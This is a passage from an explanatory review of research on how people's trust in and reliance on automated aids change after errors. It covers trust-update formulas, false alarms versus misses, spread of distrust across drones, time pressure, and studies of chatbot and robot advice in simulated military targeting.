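Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people in an earlier experiment by Yang and colleagues. The participants steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats. An automated detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable issued alerts to help them. They completed 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after each one, so the data include trust ratings that followed many errors.

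The researchers fitted the model to each person's first ten ratings and then gave it one new rating every ten trials. Its predictions were typically off by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for another model. All three used only the detector's record and the trust ratings. The model's error fell to 0.059 with a new rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Some of its accuracy therefore came from regular new ratings, which a crew in combat would have little time to provide.

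The data support the model's general shape for most participants. Failures usually affected trust more than successes did, and people tended to view the detector favourably at first, as Dzindolet's students had. Trust changed mostly early on, and then ratings settled.

Some participants did not fit the pattern. Four reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the detector did. Guo and Yang called such people disbelievers, and called those whose ratings swung widely oscillators. An average curve would describe neither type, and a commander could not count on 16 good warnings to raise a disbeliever's trust.

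The experiment does not directly test the long recoveries in the worked example. With a 90% reliable detector, the chance that the next 16 trials all succeed is about 19%, and the chance that the next 56 do is about 0.3%. Almost no participant can have watched a detector work perfectly for long enough to see whether trust returned to 0.93. The model also assumes that reliability stays constant, so it cannot represent a repair or software update that makes the old record irrelevant.

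### Early, late and repeated failures

In the model, the order of events does not affect the final level of trust. Suppose the operator with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2 now experiences 20 successes and one failure. If the failure comes first, trust drops by 0.23 and then climbs to 0.82. If it comes last, trust climbs to 0.93 and then drops by 0.11, also to 0.82. The early failure causes a larger drop and leaves trust lower for most of the period, but a questionnaire at the end would show no difference.

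Guo and Yang's results offer some support for this, since participants' ratings changed most in the early trials. However, this was not a controlled comparison of the same failure at two times. Participants were also getting used to the task, and they may have been less willing to change a rating after giving dozens. Sanchez, in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, observed that earlier research had focused on how often automation made errors and had "almost completely ignored" how the errors were spread over time.

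Order may matter more than the model implies, because an early failure may lead the operator to stop using the system. With a controller or launcher, an operator who stops using it doesn't see the later successes that would have rebuilt trust. The totals in the formula should therefore count only what the operator saw. In the example, an operator who gives up after the first failure stays at 0.57, while one who sees the failure last ends at 0.82.

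Late failures could also do more harm than the model predicts. In the formula, a long run of successes protects trust against the next failure, but such a run may also persuade the operator that the system never fails. Lee and See report that people who expect perfect performance may stop using automation when they find it imperfect. The drone experiment cannot settle which effect is stronger, because even the best detector was wrong about once in ten trials, so few people could have come to think it perfect. Operators might come to think that of a missile-warning system that has been right for a year, but a one-hour experiment can hardly reproduce those conditions.

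The table applies the same illustrative weights to failures that come one after another.

| | Before | After 1 failure | After 2 failures | After 3 failures | Successes then needed to restore trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 8, *b* = 2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 48 |
| *a* = 28, *b* = 2 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 168 |

Each new failure lowers trust by less than the one before, but recovering from it takes just as many additional successes. For the operator with the shorter record, the third failure lowers trust by only 0.08 but still adds 16 successes to the recovery. A researcher who measured only the drop might think that people were getting used to failures.

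In the plant experiments, trust in a controller with a chronic fault stopped falling once operators understood the fault and had found a way round it, although the fault was still there. The formula doesn't capture this, because it counts every failure against the system permanently. A crew that works out that its radar software mislabels helicopters only when they hover has reason to stop lowering its trust in the labels on everything else. Three failures with the same known cause should therefore reduce trust much less than three unexplained failures.

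### Does less trust mean less reliance?

The early plant studies found a close link between trust and use. Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between the two. Operators used automation they trusted and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. In Lee's second experiment, a model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. The model combined trust with self-confidence and each operator's bias towards automatic or manual control, so trust alone would explain less.

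Later evidence points to a weaker link between trust and use. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, better reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised use. If the same holds when reliability gets worse, trust ratings collected after a failure will overstate how much people's behaviour has changed.

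The two sets of findings are compatible, because trust and reliance can rise and fall together in each person over time without being positively correlated across people. Suppose one operator rates an aid between 4 and 6 out of 10 and uses it on 80% to 90% of trials, while another rates it between 7 and 9 and uses it on 40% to 50%. Each may use the aid more on days when he or she trusts it more, even though the more trusting operator uses it less overall. Lee's model allowed for such differences through the individual biases, which corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor way to identify the crew member who relies on a system most, but a fall in one person's score may still be worth investigating.

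Research on modern AI has added little direct evidence about what happens after an error. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and found that only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), had deliberately introduced AI errors. According to the review, trust in that study fell modestly and reliance fell less. This agrees with Patton and Wickens, but it is one experiment in a small review that was not intended to be comprehensive.

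Self-confidence can explain why a loss of trust sometimes leaves behaviour unchanged. Suppose that operators use automation whenever they trust it more than they trust themselves, and that both operators from the worked example rate their own ability at 0.70. After one failure, the first operator's trust falls from 0.80 to 0.57, and that operator switches to manual control. The second operator's trust falls from 0.93 to 0.82, still above 0.70, so that operator keeps using the automation. The first operator would return to the automation after seeing seven successes, well before trust was back at 0.80, provided that the successes were visible from manual control.

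The task may also leave people no choice but to rely on the robot. In the box-moving game, participants could carry light boxes alone, and medium boxes too, but thirty times more slowly than normal. Heavy boxes always required the robot, so even a player who had lost all faith in it would still have to work with it to move one.

People may instead keep using the system but watch it more closely. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it. Counting how often they used the controllers would not reveal this change, even though closer checking might prevent the next accident. But checking takes time, so operators facing a short deadline may have to choose between using the system unchecked and not using it.

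Continuing to rely on an aid after an error can be good or bad. The students in Dzindolet's study would have done better to keep using a reliable aid after seeing it fail, and an operator who abandons a controller after one transient fault may do the job worse by hand. Fike and colleagues describe the persistent reliance in the Klingbeil experiment as overreliance, but the amount of reliance alone cannot show whether it led to worse decisions.

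## Which errors reduce use most, and does distrust spread?

False alarms and missed threats tend to discourage different behaviour in people who operate warning systems. Operators may stop acting on alerts after many false alarms. If they have lived through an attack that the system missed, they may no longer feel safe when it is silent and may start watching the raw radar picture themselves.

### Alerts and silence

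In papers published in 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer distinguished "compliance", which is acting on an alert, from "reliance", which is holding back while there is no alert. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, uses the same definitions. Since "reliance" usually covers both behaviours, "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second.

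In theory, false alarms and misses should affect operators' behaviour differently. False alarms lower the share of alerts that are true, so they should make operators less willing to act on alerts. A crew whose system often raises false alarms should therefore treat alerts with suspicion but get on with other work between them. Misses make silence a less reliable sign of safety, so they should make operators less willing to relax when the system is silent. A crew whose system often misses threats should act on every alert at once but keep checking the raw data during silence, which takes attention away from its other work.

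### Experiments with simulated drones

Dixon and Wickens tested the theory in an experiment published in 2006. Pilots flew a simulated drone along a route and searched for targets while an auditory alert announced failures on four gauges. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports that more misses reduced only the pilots' reliance on silence, but more false alarms appeared to reduce both that reliance and their compliance with alerts. The evidence for the false-alarm finding was weak because the experiment measured the pilots' other work too crudely and included only a few errors of each kind.

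In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), Wickens, Dixon and colleagues repeated part of that experiment and tracked the pilots' eyes. They divided 39 student pilots into four groups. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, one had an aid that made three false alarms and one miss, and one had an aid that made three misses and one false alarm.

The groups differed most when a gauge failed while the pilots were inspecting a target. After an alert, pilots with a perfect aid took 4.5 seconds on average to look at the gauges, and pilots with a miss-prone aid took 4.0 seconds. Pilots whose aid was prone to false alarms took 16 seconds, then examined the gauges for about 7.5 seconds longer than the perfect-aid group before responding. Each failure lasted only 30 seconds, and the false-alarm group caught 42% of them, compared with 58% for the miss-prone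 group and 92% for pilots with no aid. Each group had only about ten pilots, but differences this large would matter in flight.

In quieter periods, pilots with the miss-prone aid spent 18.6% of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 13.0% for those with no aid, as the theory predicts. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid looked twice as much as those with the perfect aid (11.3% against 5.7%), although the theory predicts that both groups would look about equally rarely. The pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid had some reason to check the gauges more, because their aid had also missed a failure.

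Dixon and colleagues removed this complication by using one aid that never missed a failure and another that never gave a false alarm. Thirty-two undergraduates used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they checked whether the value on a dial was within limits that changed every 30 seconds. Half of the 80 trials contained a failure. The false-alarm-prone aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alerts, while the miss-prone aid missed 32 of the 40 failures. Participants knew which kind of error to expect, and the screen showed after each trial whether they had responded correctly. The experiment therefore measured behaviour during a long run of expected errors, not how behaviour changed after a single unexpected one.

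| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to report a failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to report a failure that the aid announced | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (*d*′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Misses did not slow participants' responses to alerts, but false alarms made them about four times slower because they checked the dial first. They eventually agreed with 93% of the true alerts and 35% of the false ones. Participants with the miss-prone aid watched so closely that they overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed, but they also reported failures on 18% of the trials that had neither an alert nor a failure.

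False alarms also affected behaviour when the aid was silent. Before any failure or alert, joystick error averaged 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid, 182 with the miss-prone aid, and at most 131 in each of the other groups. The difference between the two faulty aids was not statistically significant, but the false-alarm group did significantly worse than the perfect-aid group even on trials with no alerts. The false-alarm group was apparently watching the dial unnecessarily, since their aid never missed a failure.

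Dixon and colleagues suggested that frequent alerts may have disrupted the joystick task, or that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole aid as unreliable. They also suggested that participants checked the dial early to prepare for the next alert, although this did not make their decisions faster. The last explanation is quite plausible because the aid gave an alert on 72 of the 80 trials, and participants knew that many would be false. They could have believed that silence was safe and still wanted to check the dial early. An air-defence crew whose screen rarely shows an alert would have much less reason to do so.

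Later experiments have produced mixed results on whether misses also make people less ready to act on alerts, though at least one found a small effect. In these simulations, false alarms generally reduced use more than an equal number of misses did. But the simulated errors harmed no one and occurred repeatedly. A single missed missile that killed members of the crew might affect the survivors' behaviour more than dozens of false alarms, and experiments of this kind could not show that.

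### When most alerts are false

The aid that gave 32 false alerts was very poor, raising an alert on 80% of the safe trials. Even so, 40 of its 72 alerts (56%) were true, because half of all trials contained a failure. Real attacks are much rarer, so a much smaller share of alerts can be true even with a far better system.

The warning system described earlier detects 95% of threats and flags 5% of harmless tracks. When 10 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, it gives on average 9.5 true alerts and 49.5 false ones. Only about 16% of its alerts are true, so the crew is right to doubt them. The crew is also right to relax when there is no alert, because only one in about 1,900 unflagged tracks is hostile.

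An operator who doubts an alert may still be right to act on it. The probability threshold given earlier for firing, *F* / (*F* + *M*), applies to any response to an alert if *F* is the harm from acting on a false alert and *M* the harm from failing to act on a true one. In the example, acting on all 59 alerts causes a total harm of 49.5 × *F* and ignoring them all causes 9.5 × *M*, so acting is better whenever *M* is more than about 5.2 times *F*, which agrees with the threshold.

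The answer depends on which action the crew is considering. The cost ratios in this table are invented.

| Response to the alert | Cost of missing a threat, if a false action costs 1 | Probability needed | Right response at 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the raw radar data | 200 | 0.5% | Look |
| Send people to shelter | 50 | 2% | Shelter |
| Fire where no friendly aircraft can be present | 10 | 9% | Fire |
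| Fire where the track may be a friendly aircraft | 1 | 50% | Hold fire |

A crew that takes shelter but holds its fire has handled the alert correctly, but an observer who counted only launches would record that it had rejected the system's advice. A crew that does nothing has made a mistake, even though five out of six alerts are false. The number of ignored alerts is therefore poor evidence of disuse unless the researcher also knows the consequences each response would have had.

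If a second, equally accurate sensor also flags the track, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the probability that the track is hostile rises from 16% to 78%. That is high enough to justify firing if shooting down a friend is as bad as letting an attacker through, but not if it is nine times worse. The second sensor adds little information if the same flock of birds can fool both. If the crew has no time to consult it, they have to decide based on the 16% probability.

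By this standard, the undergraduates in Dixon and colleagues' experiment behaved sensibly. If both errors were equally bad, accepting every alert would have been only just worthwhile, since 56% were true. Checking was better, because the dial was accurate and participants had at least 18 seconds to respond. The caution of the student pilots in the eye-tracking experiment is harder to justify. Most of the alerts from their false-alarm-prone aid were true, and by the time they looked, more than half of the 30 seconds had usually passed. Their caution would have been reasonable if checking had been quick, but they were also busy inspecting a target.

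Designers can reduce false alarms by making a system less sensitive, but it will then miss more threats. Suppose a stricter setting detects 80% of the 10 hostile tracks and flags 1% of the others. It gives 8 true alerts and 9.9 false ones, so 45% of its alerts are true, but it misses an average of 2 hostile tracks, compared with 0.5 at the sensitive setting. If the crew acts on every alert, the sensitive setting is better only when missing a threat is more than about 26 times as harmful as acting on a false alert.

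That comparison assumes that the crew keeps responding to alerts. If false alarms lead the crew to act on only half of the sensitive system's alerts, chosen more or less at random, 5.25 attackers get through and the crew still takes 24.75 needless actions. A crew that acts on every alert from the stricter system lets only two attackers through and takes 9.9 needless actions. Choosing a sensitive setting to avoid missing attacks may therefore allow more of them to succeed.

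Alerts can also show how likely the threat is, which lets operators respond to a weak alert with little effort and save more demanding actions for a strong one. *Differential Effects of Likelihood Alarm Technology and False-Alarm vs. Miss Prone Automation* (Clark, Peyton and Bustamante, 2009) tested such alerts with 100 university students who flew a simulated drone and decided when to release a weapon. The students made the most accurate decisions with these alerts. But the simulation was simple, and releasing the weapon was a secondary task.

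### Errors on easy tasks

Errors of the same type can also reduce trust more when they occur on easy tasks. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had participants search for targets with an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In another, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult trials, and its errors were either misses or false alarms. In both experiments, participants whose aid had failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on difficult trials than participants whose aid had failed only on difficult ones.

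One reason is that errors on easy trials are obvious. The participant can see the target and knows the aid is wrong, whereas on a difficult trial the participant may not know the right answer and so may never notice the error. Errors on easy trials can also lead participants to conclude that an aid that can't find an obvious target will surely fail to find a hidden one.

Software that fails at a task people find easy may still succeed at one they find hard. A recruit who fails to recognise a tank in an open field will probably do no better in a wood. But an image recogniser might mislabel a lorry in full daylight because its training images contained no lorries of that colour, and still pick out a half-hidden vehicle from its heat. An operator who judges the software by human standards will stop using it for hard tasks, where its help is most valuable.

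Suppose an operator working alone identifies 99% of easy targets and 60% of difficult ones, while the software identifies 90% of both. The operator does best by overruling the software on easy targets and following it on difficult ones. If a few glaring errors lead the operator to ignore the software altogether, accuracy on difficult targets falls from 90% to 60%, while accuracy on easy targets stays at 99%.

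Sometimes an error on an easy task reveals a general fault, such as a misaligned camera, and the operator is then right to doubt the system's answers on difficult tasks too. The operator has to work out whether the cause of the error also affects other answers. The same problem arises when a system has several parts.

### Does one faulty component discredit the rest?

Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, considers a driver whose adaptive cruise control fails. The driver has component-specific trust if they then distrust only the cruise control, and system-wide trust if they also lose trust in the car's other automated functions. Researchers call this loss of trust in working components the pull-down effect, or the contagion effect.

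In an experiment Keller and Rice reported in 2009, participants used several aids of differing reliability. Errors by the unreliable aids lowered trust in the reliable ones, according to Mator and Piper's summary in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*. In an air-defence system, this could lead a crew to ignore a correct missile warning because the system had repeatedly misidentified aircraft.

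It is reasonable for distrust to spread between components that share a cause of failure. Suppose four drones each normally fail on 2% of missions. One fails, and the pilot thinks there is a 25% chance that the cause is a software fault in all four, which would make each drone fail on 30% of missions. Each of the other drones then has a 9% chance of failing on its next mission (25% of 30% plus 75% of 2%). The pilot should trust them somewhat less than before, but much more than the one that failed. If mechanics then find a damaged engine on the failed drone, the pilot's trust in the others should return to its old level, even if they have not completed any more missions.

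The best military evidence on whether distrust spreads comes from *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, a study of fighter pilots published in 2024 by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues. Thirteen experienced pilots, some of them retired, flew six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator while supervising four drones of the kind the Air Force calls collaborative combat aircraft. All four drones flew perfectly in two scenarios. In the other four scenarios, one drone lagged behind its place in the formation and then corrected itself.

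Mator and Piper described the procedure while the researchers were still collecting data. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the lagging drone before an air battle manager told them about it over the headset, so every pilot learned of the error. At the end of a scenario, each pilot chose one drone to strike a high-value target on the ground, then rated their trust in the drones, the severity of any error and the mental effort each drone had demanded. The study therefore recorded both the pilots' opinions of the drones and their use of them after an error.

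*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that pilots' trust in the working drones did not fall significantly when one of the four was faulty. The pilots judged each drone on its own behaviour, whereas participants in earlier laboratory work had let one aid's errors affect how they judged the others. The faulty drone required more mental effort than the working ones, and pilots reported less effort with drones they trusted more. A faulty component can therefore burden a pilot who still trusts the rest of the system, because the pilot has to monitor it.

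The researchers also tested whether pilots would distinguish between the drones more easily if they appeared to be different types. In some scenarios all four had the same name, SNAKE or LION, and in others there were two of each, with suggested differences in capability. Mixing the types made no detectable difference to the pilots' attitudes or behaviour. Lyons told Dolan that the result surprised him, and that the mission may have given pilots too little reason to care which type they used.

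The study had no comparison group of students or new pilots, so it cannot show whether the result came from the pilots' experience of judging wingmen one at a time or from other ways the study differed from earlier work. The error was also mild, corrected itself, and was easy to attribute to one aircraft. If a drone had attacked the wrong vehicle, the pilots might have worried about the software in all four. A sample of thirteen could also have missed a modest effect, and Lyons called for replication with other people and tasks.

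The pilot had to pick one of the four drones for the strike, so the choice is limited evidence of whether distrust spread. A pilot who distrusted only the lagging drone would choose one of the other three, and so would a pilot who had lost some trust in all four but most in that one. A better test of the pull-down effect would let the pilot do the strike without a drone, or would record how closely the pilot watched the other three.

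Distrust might also spread from one mission to the next. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience directed four drones from an F-16 simulator. On each of four missions, they saw a confidence score for each of five tracks, based on the drones' combined sensor data, and decided which tracks were real air-defence targets and which were decoys. They later learned whether they had been right. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.82 on missions where the recommendations were good or started well, and 2.37 on missions where they were bad or started badly. Participants also followed fewer recommendations on the missions with bad recommendations or a bad start.

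Scielzo and Lin concluded that a new mission reset participants' trust. If so, a crew might begin its next shift without the distrust from its last one. That would be helpful if engineers had repaired the system overnight and dangerous if they had not. But the researchers varied the order of the missions between participants, so distrust carried over from a bad mission would have spread across the averages for all four missions. To detect it, they would need to compare trust at the start of the same mission between people who had just flown a good mission and those who had just flown a bad one.

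## What does time pressure do to reliance after an error?

An operator who has just seen a system fail often has no more time for the next decision than for the last one, and must either rely on the system again or make a hurried judgement of their own.

Time pressure could either increase or reduce operators' reliance on AI after an error. They may rely on it more because they have no time to check its answers, or they may be shaken by the error and fall back on habit and their own judgement. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) found support for both predictions in earlier research on demanding tasks. Some studies suggested that people use automation more when a task is hard to reduce their workload, while others suggested that they stop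 using it because they feel more vulnerable or less in control.

An operator who falls back on habit may still rely on the system. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that high stress can shift people from deliberate to intuitive decisions. A rifleman who learned to shoot without a computer may then ignore the label in the sight, while a crew that has accepted thousands of correct labels may accept the next one even when badly shaken.

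Both predictions describe how operators behave. Whether they should still rely on the system after an error depends on how reliable it remains and how well they can decide without it in the time available.

### When should an operator stop using the system?

Suppose an identification system is right 90% of the time in normal conditions and 30% of the time when an enemy jams it. At the start of a raid, the operator puts the chance of jamming at 5%, and any jamming lasts for the whole raid. With only seconds to decide, the operator is right 70% of the time without the system.

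Before any error, the system's expected reliability is 87% (95% of 90% plus 5% of 30%). In 1,000 such raids, the first label would be wrong in about 35 of the 50 jammed raids and 95 of the 950 others. After one error, the chance of jamming is therefore 35 in 130, or 27%, and the expected reliability of the next label is about 74%. That is still above 70%, so a hurried operator should keep using the system. Two errors in a row would occur in about 24.5 of the jammed raids and 9.5 of the others. The chance of jamming is then 72% and the expected reliability about 47%, so the operator should decide alone.

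The effect of an error depends heavily on the operator's initial estimate of the chance of jamming. Expected reliability falls below 70% once the estimated chance of jamming exceeds one third, and a single error raises the estimate above one third if it started above about 6.7%. An operator who started at 10% would be at 44% after one error, with an expected reliability of 64%. If two crews saw the same error on the same system but only one had heard that jammers were in the area, that crew could be right to stop relying on the system while the other was right to carry on.

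In this setting, relying on the AI for too long reduces accuracy more than abandoning it too early. An operator who stops relying on it after one error loses about 4 percentage points of accuracy on the next decision, while one who keeps relying on it after two consecutive errors loses about 23.

Correct labels are evidence too. Each error multiplies the odds of jamming by seven, because errors are seven times as common under jamming. Each correct label divides those odds by three, so two correct labels more than cancel one error. If six correct labels separate two errors, the expected reliability is almost 90%, and an operator who remembers only the errors will abandon a system that is probably working normally. With the weights used earlier for Guo and Yang's formula, trust took 16 successes to recover from one failure. An operator who waited for trust to recover would work alone for much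 longer than this calculation justifies.

All of this assumes that the operator soon finds out whether each label was right. In a raid, they may learn within seconds that a friendly aircraft was labelled hostile, because its pilot complains over the radio, but hear nothing about the correct labels, so errors seem more frequent than they are. If the operator gets no feedback, they have no reason to change the original estimate of 5%, however badly the system is performing.

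The answer changes if the operator has enough time to reach, say, 92% accuracy alone. The system is 87% accurate with jamming and 90% accurate without it, so the operator should not defer to it in either case. Its label is still useful as a second opinion. If friendly and hostile tracks are equally common and the two judgements err independently, they are right about 99% of the time when they agree, and a disagreement is a reason to look again.

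Comparing accuracy in this way treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If shooting down a friend is nine times as bad as letting an attacker through, the operator needs to be at least 90% sure before firing. Suppose the system labels a track hostile and the operator's own hurried judgement is the same. On the same assumptions, the probability that the track is hostile is 94% before any error but only 87% after one. The system is still the operator's best guide after that error, but its agreement with the operator is no longer enough to meet the 90% threshold for firing.

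### How a deadline changes the weight of advice

Psychologists often describe quick choices with evidence-accumulation models. In these models, a person gathers noisy evidence for two answers and responds when the balance for one reaches a threshold. A deadline lowers the threshold because the person has to respond on less evidence. Advice moves the starting point towards the answer the system recommends.

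A simple version measures the balance of evidence in log odds. If *p* is the operator's probability that a track is hostile, the balance is

*L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

*L* is zero when the two answers seem equally likely. A radar return that attackers produce three times as often as friendly aircraft adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to *L*. The operator answers "hostile" when *L* reaches *B* and "friendly" when it reaches −*B*. An operator who weighs the evidence correctly is right with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*B*)). In the jamming example, the hurried operator's threshold of 0.85 therefore gives 70% accuracy, and the unhurried operator's threshold of 2.44 gives 92%.

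If the operator believes the advice is right with probability *r*, the advice shifts the balance by ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)) towards the recommended answer. The table shows the results if the operator's beliefs follow the calculation above and the label arrives before any other evidence.

| Errors seen | Expected reliability | Shift from the label | Wrong labels followed by the hurried operator | Wrong labels followed by the unhurried operator |
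|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1.90 | 100% | 58% |
| One | 74% | 1.04 | 100% | 24% |
| Two in a row | 47% | −0.13 | 24% | 7% |

The hurried operator's evidence threshold is so low that the label alone meets it, even after one error. The operator therefore never looks at the radar picture and accepts every wrong label. The unhurried operator needs further evidence, which exposes many of the wrong labels, and needs more of it once an error has weakened the label's effect. After two errors, the label has almost no effect, and operators who still give the same answer as a wrong label do so mostly through their own mistakes.

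If real operators behave this way, a deadline will hide the effect of the first error and then cause a sudden change in reliance after the second. A researcher who tested hurried people after a single error might conclude that errors hardly affect their reliance.

The model can allow for both predictions. Suppose one error lowers an operator's estimate of the system's reliability to 60%. The shift is then 0.41, below the hurried threshold, so the operator has to look at the radar picture again. Under a deadline, reliance depends on whether the error lowers trust in the system below the operator's confidence in their own hurried judgement. A crew drilled to accept labels may behave as if *r* had not changed, whatever its members would say about the system afterwards.

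### Experiments that shortened the deadline

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had participants look for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of a diagnostic aid, varying the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more than those who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when reliability was low. According to *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, Rice and Keller reported the same increase in compliance in 2009.

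An operator who is less accurate than an aid can therefore benefit from being rushed into agreeing with it. Rice and colleagues suggested that time pressure might correct people's underuse of very reliable systems. That would be risky in combat, because if the enemy degraded the system, operators would still be under time pressure and would have lost the habit of checking. The experiment compared aids of different reliability and did not isolate what people did after a particular error.

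*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009) reports a Massachusetts Institute of Technology experiment in which participants planned missile strikes, using software to help match missiles to missions. They used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but did not significantly change how they solved the problem, although the task left room for different approaches. Because the pressure came late in the mission, practice with the software may account for some of the increase. The experiment did not include an automation failure, so it does not show how time pressure affects reliance after an error.

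Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024) measured how well people used automated advice, rather than how much they depended on it. Participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission by accepting or rejecting the advice, with either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Greater transparency, meaning a display that revealed more of the automation's reasoning, improved the accuracy of use and raised ratings of trust, but did not cancel the harm done by the shorter deadline.

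This result is awkward for designers who hope that an explanation can replace time to think. Operators have to read an explanation before it can help them spot bad advice, and reading uses up some of the limited time they have. The study also compared deadlines and displays, not behaviour before and after a failure.

### A language model and a 30-second limit

The studies so far used conventional or simulated aids. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested a current kind of assistant, a chatbot based on GPT-4o, at the University of Pennsylvania. Participants solved seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the timed experiment, they could consult the chatbot on all but one puzzle. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation each time.

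Of the 485 participants in that experiment, 228 had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had no limit.

| | 30-second limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot when available | 49.9% | 53.9% |
| Followed wrong advice after consulting it | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Followed correct advice after consulting it | 67.4% | 80.3% |
| Correct answers without the chatbot | 32.6% | 46.9% |
| Correct answers with the chatbot available | 38.9% | 51.9% |

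The 30-second limit made people less accurate without making them follow wrong advice more often. The experiment found no reliable evidence that the limit changed how well they separated good advice from bad. This seems to contradict Rice and colleagues, but a difference between the tasks could explain it. Participants in the puzzle experiment had to open the chat and type a question, which used up some of their time. On a radar display, the label is already there, and accepting it is the operator's fastest option.

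Timeouts also complicate the comparison. Shaw and Nave counted a puzzle as wrong when the clock ran out, so the figures may treat someone who read the advice but didn't answer in time as having rejected it. The rate of deference under the limit, among people who did answer, could then have been higher than the table suggests.

An opinion article on military AI has already misreported the experiment. In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, published in Stanford's student newspaper, Gupta (2026) wrote that the 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds of surrendering to a faulty AI. But the odds of following wrong advice after consulting the chatbot did not rise; they were about 2.6 to 1 with the limit and 2.9 to 1 without it. The limit did cut the odds of a correct answer by about two-thirds among participants who used the chatbot once or never, but those people were mostly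 relying on themselves.

Participants in the timed experiment received no feedback on their answers, so many of them probably never noticed the chatbot's errors and experienced no trust violation. In an untimed experiment with 359 people, those who could use the chatbot were more confident in their answers than those who could not (77% versus 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

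Another experiment, with 450 people and no time limit, comes closer to showing the effect of noticed errors. Some participants learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right, and earned money for correct answers. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0% for participants without feedback or payment, and followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%). Feedback and payment together made them more selective, with no sign of a general loss of trust. Because these participants received both, the experiment cannot show how much knowing about past errors contributed. It also did not test whether people would remain as selective with a 30-second time limit.

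### Weak evidence and heavy workload

People can lack evidence even when they have enough time to decide. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations of drone strikes, one with 135 students and one with 423 people online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

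The robot's opinion was random, though participants did not know this. When it disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and the online participants 67.3%. On those trials, the students' accuracy fell from an initial 72.1% to 53.8%, and the online participants' accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. It had also implied that it could process the images, and the online participants on average rated its ability at the task above their own.

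Participants answered before hearing the robot's advice, so the experiment shows that the advice changed minds, not just that people agreed with it. The pattern also fits an evidence-accumulation account, because advice had the most effect on people whose own evidence was weak. Students who reversed their answer had been 49% confident in it on average, compared with 66% for those who kept theirs.

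The study by Holbrook and colleagues is sometimes relevant to hurried decisions, but only the images passed quickly, and participants could then take as long as they liked to answer. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so the researchers observed deference to bad advice without an error that participants could recognise. In both experiments, people were less willing to reverse an initial judgement that the target was civilian than one that it was an enemy. The researchers inferred that bad advice to attack might be somewhat easier to resist than bad advice to hold fire.

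A heavy workload can also limit the time for checking, even without a deadline. Ranes and colleagues had 17 active-duty US Army aviators manage four tasks at once in a flight-related simulation. Each pilot completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that was 90% reliable. Pilots could switch on the automation for any task themselves or respond to a prompt that appeared when their performance slipped.

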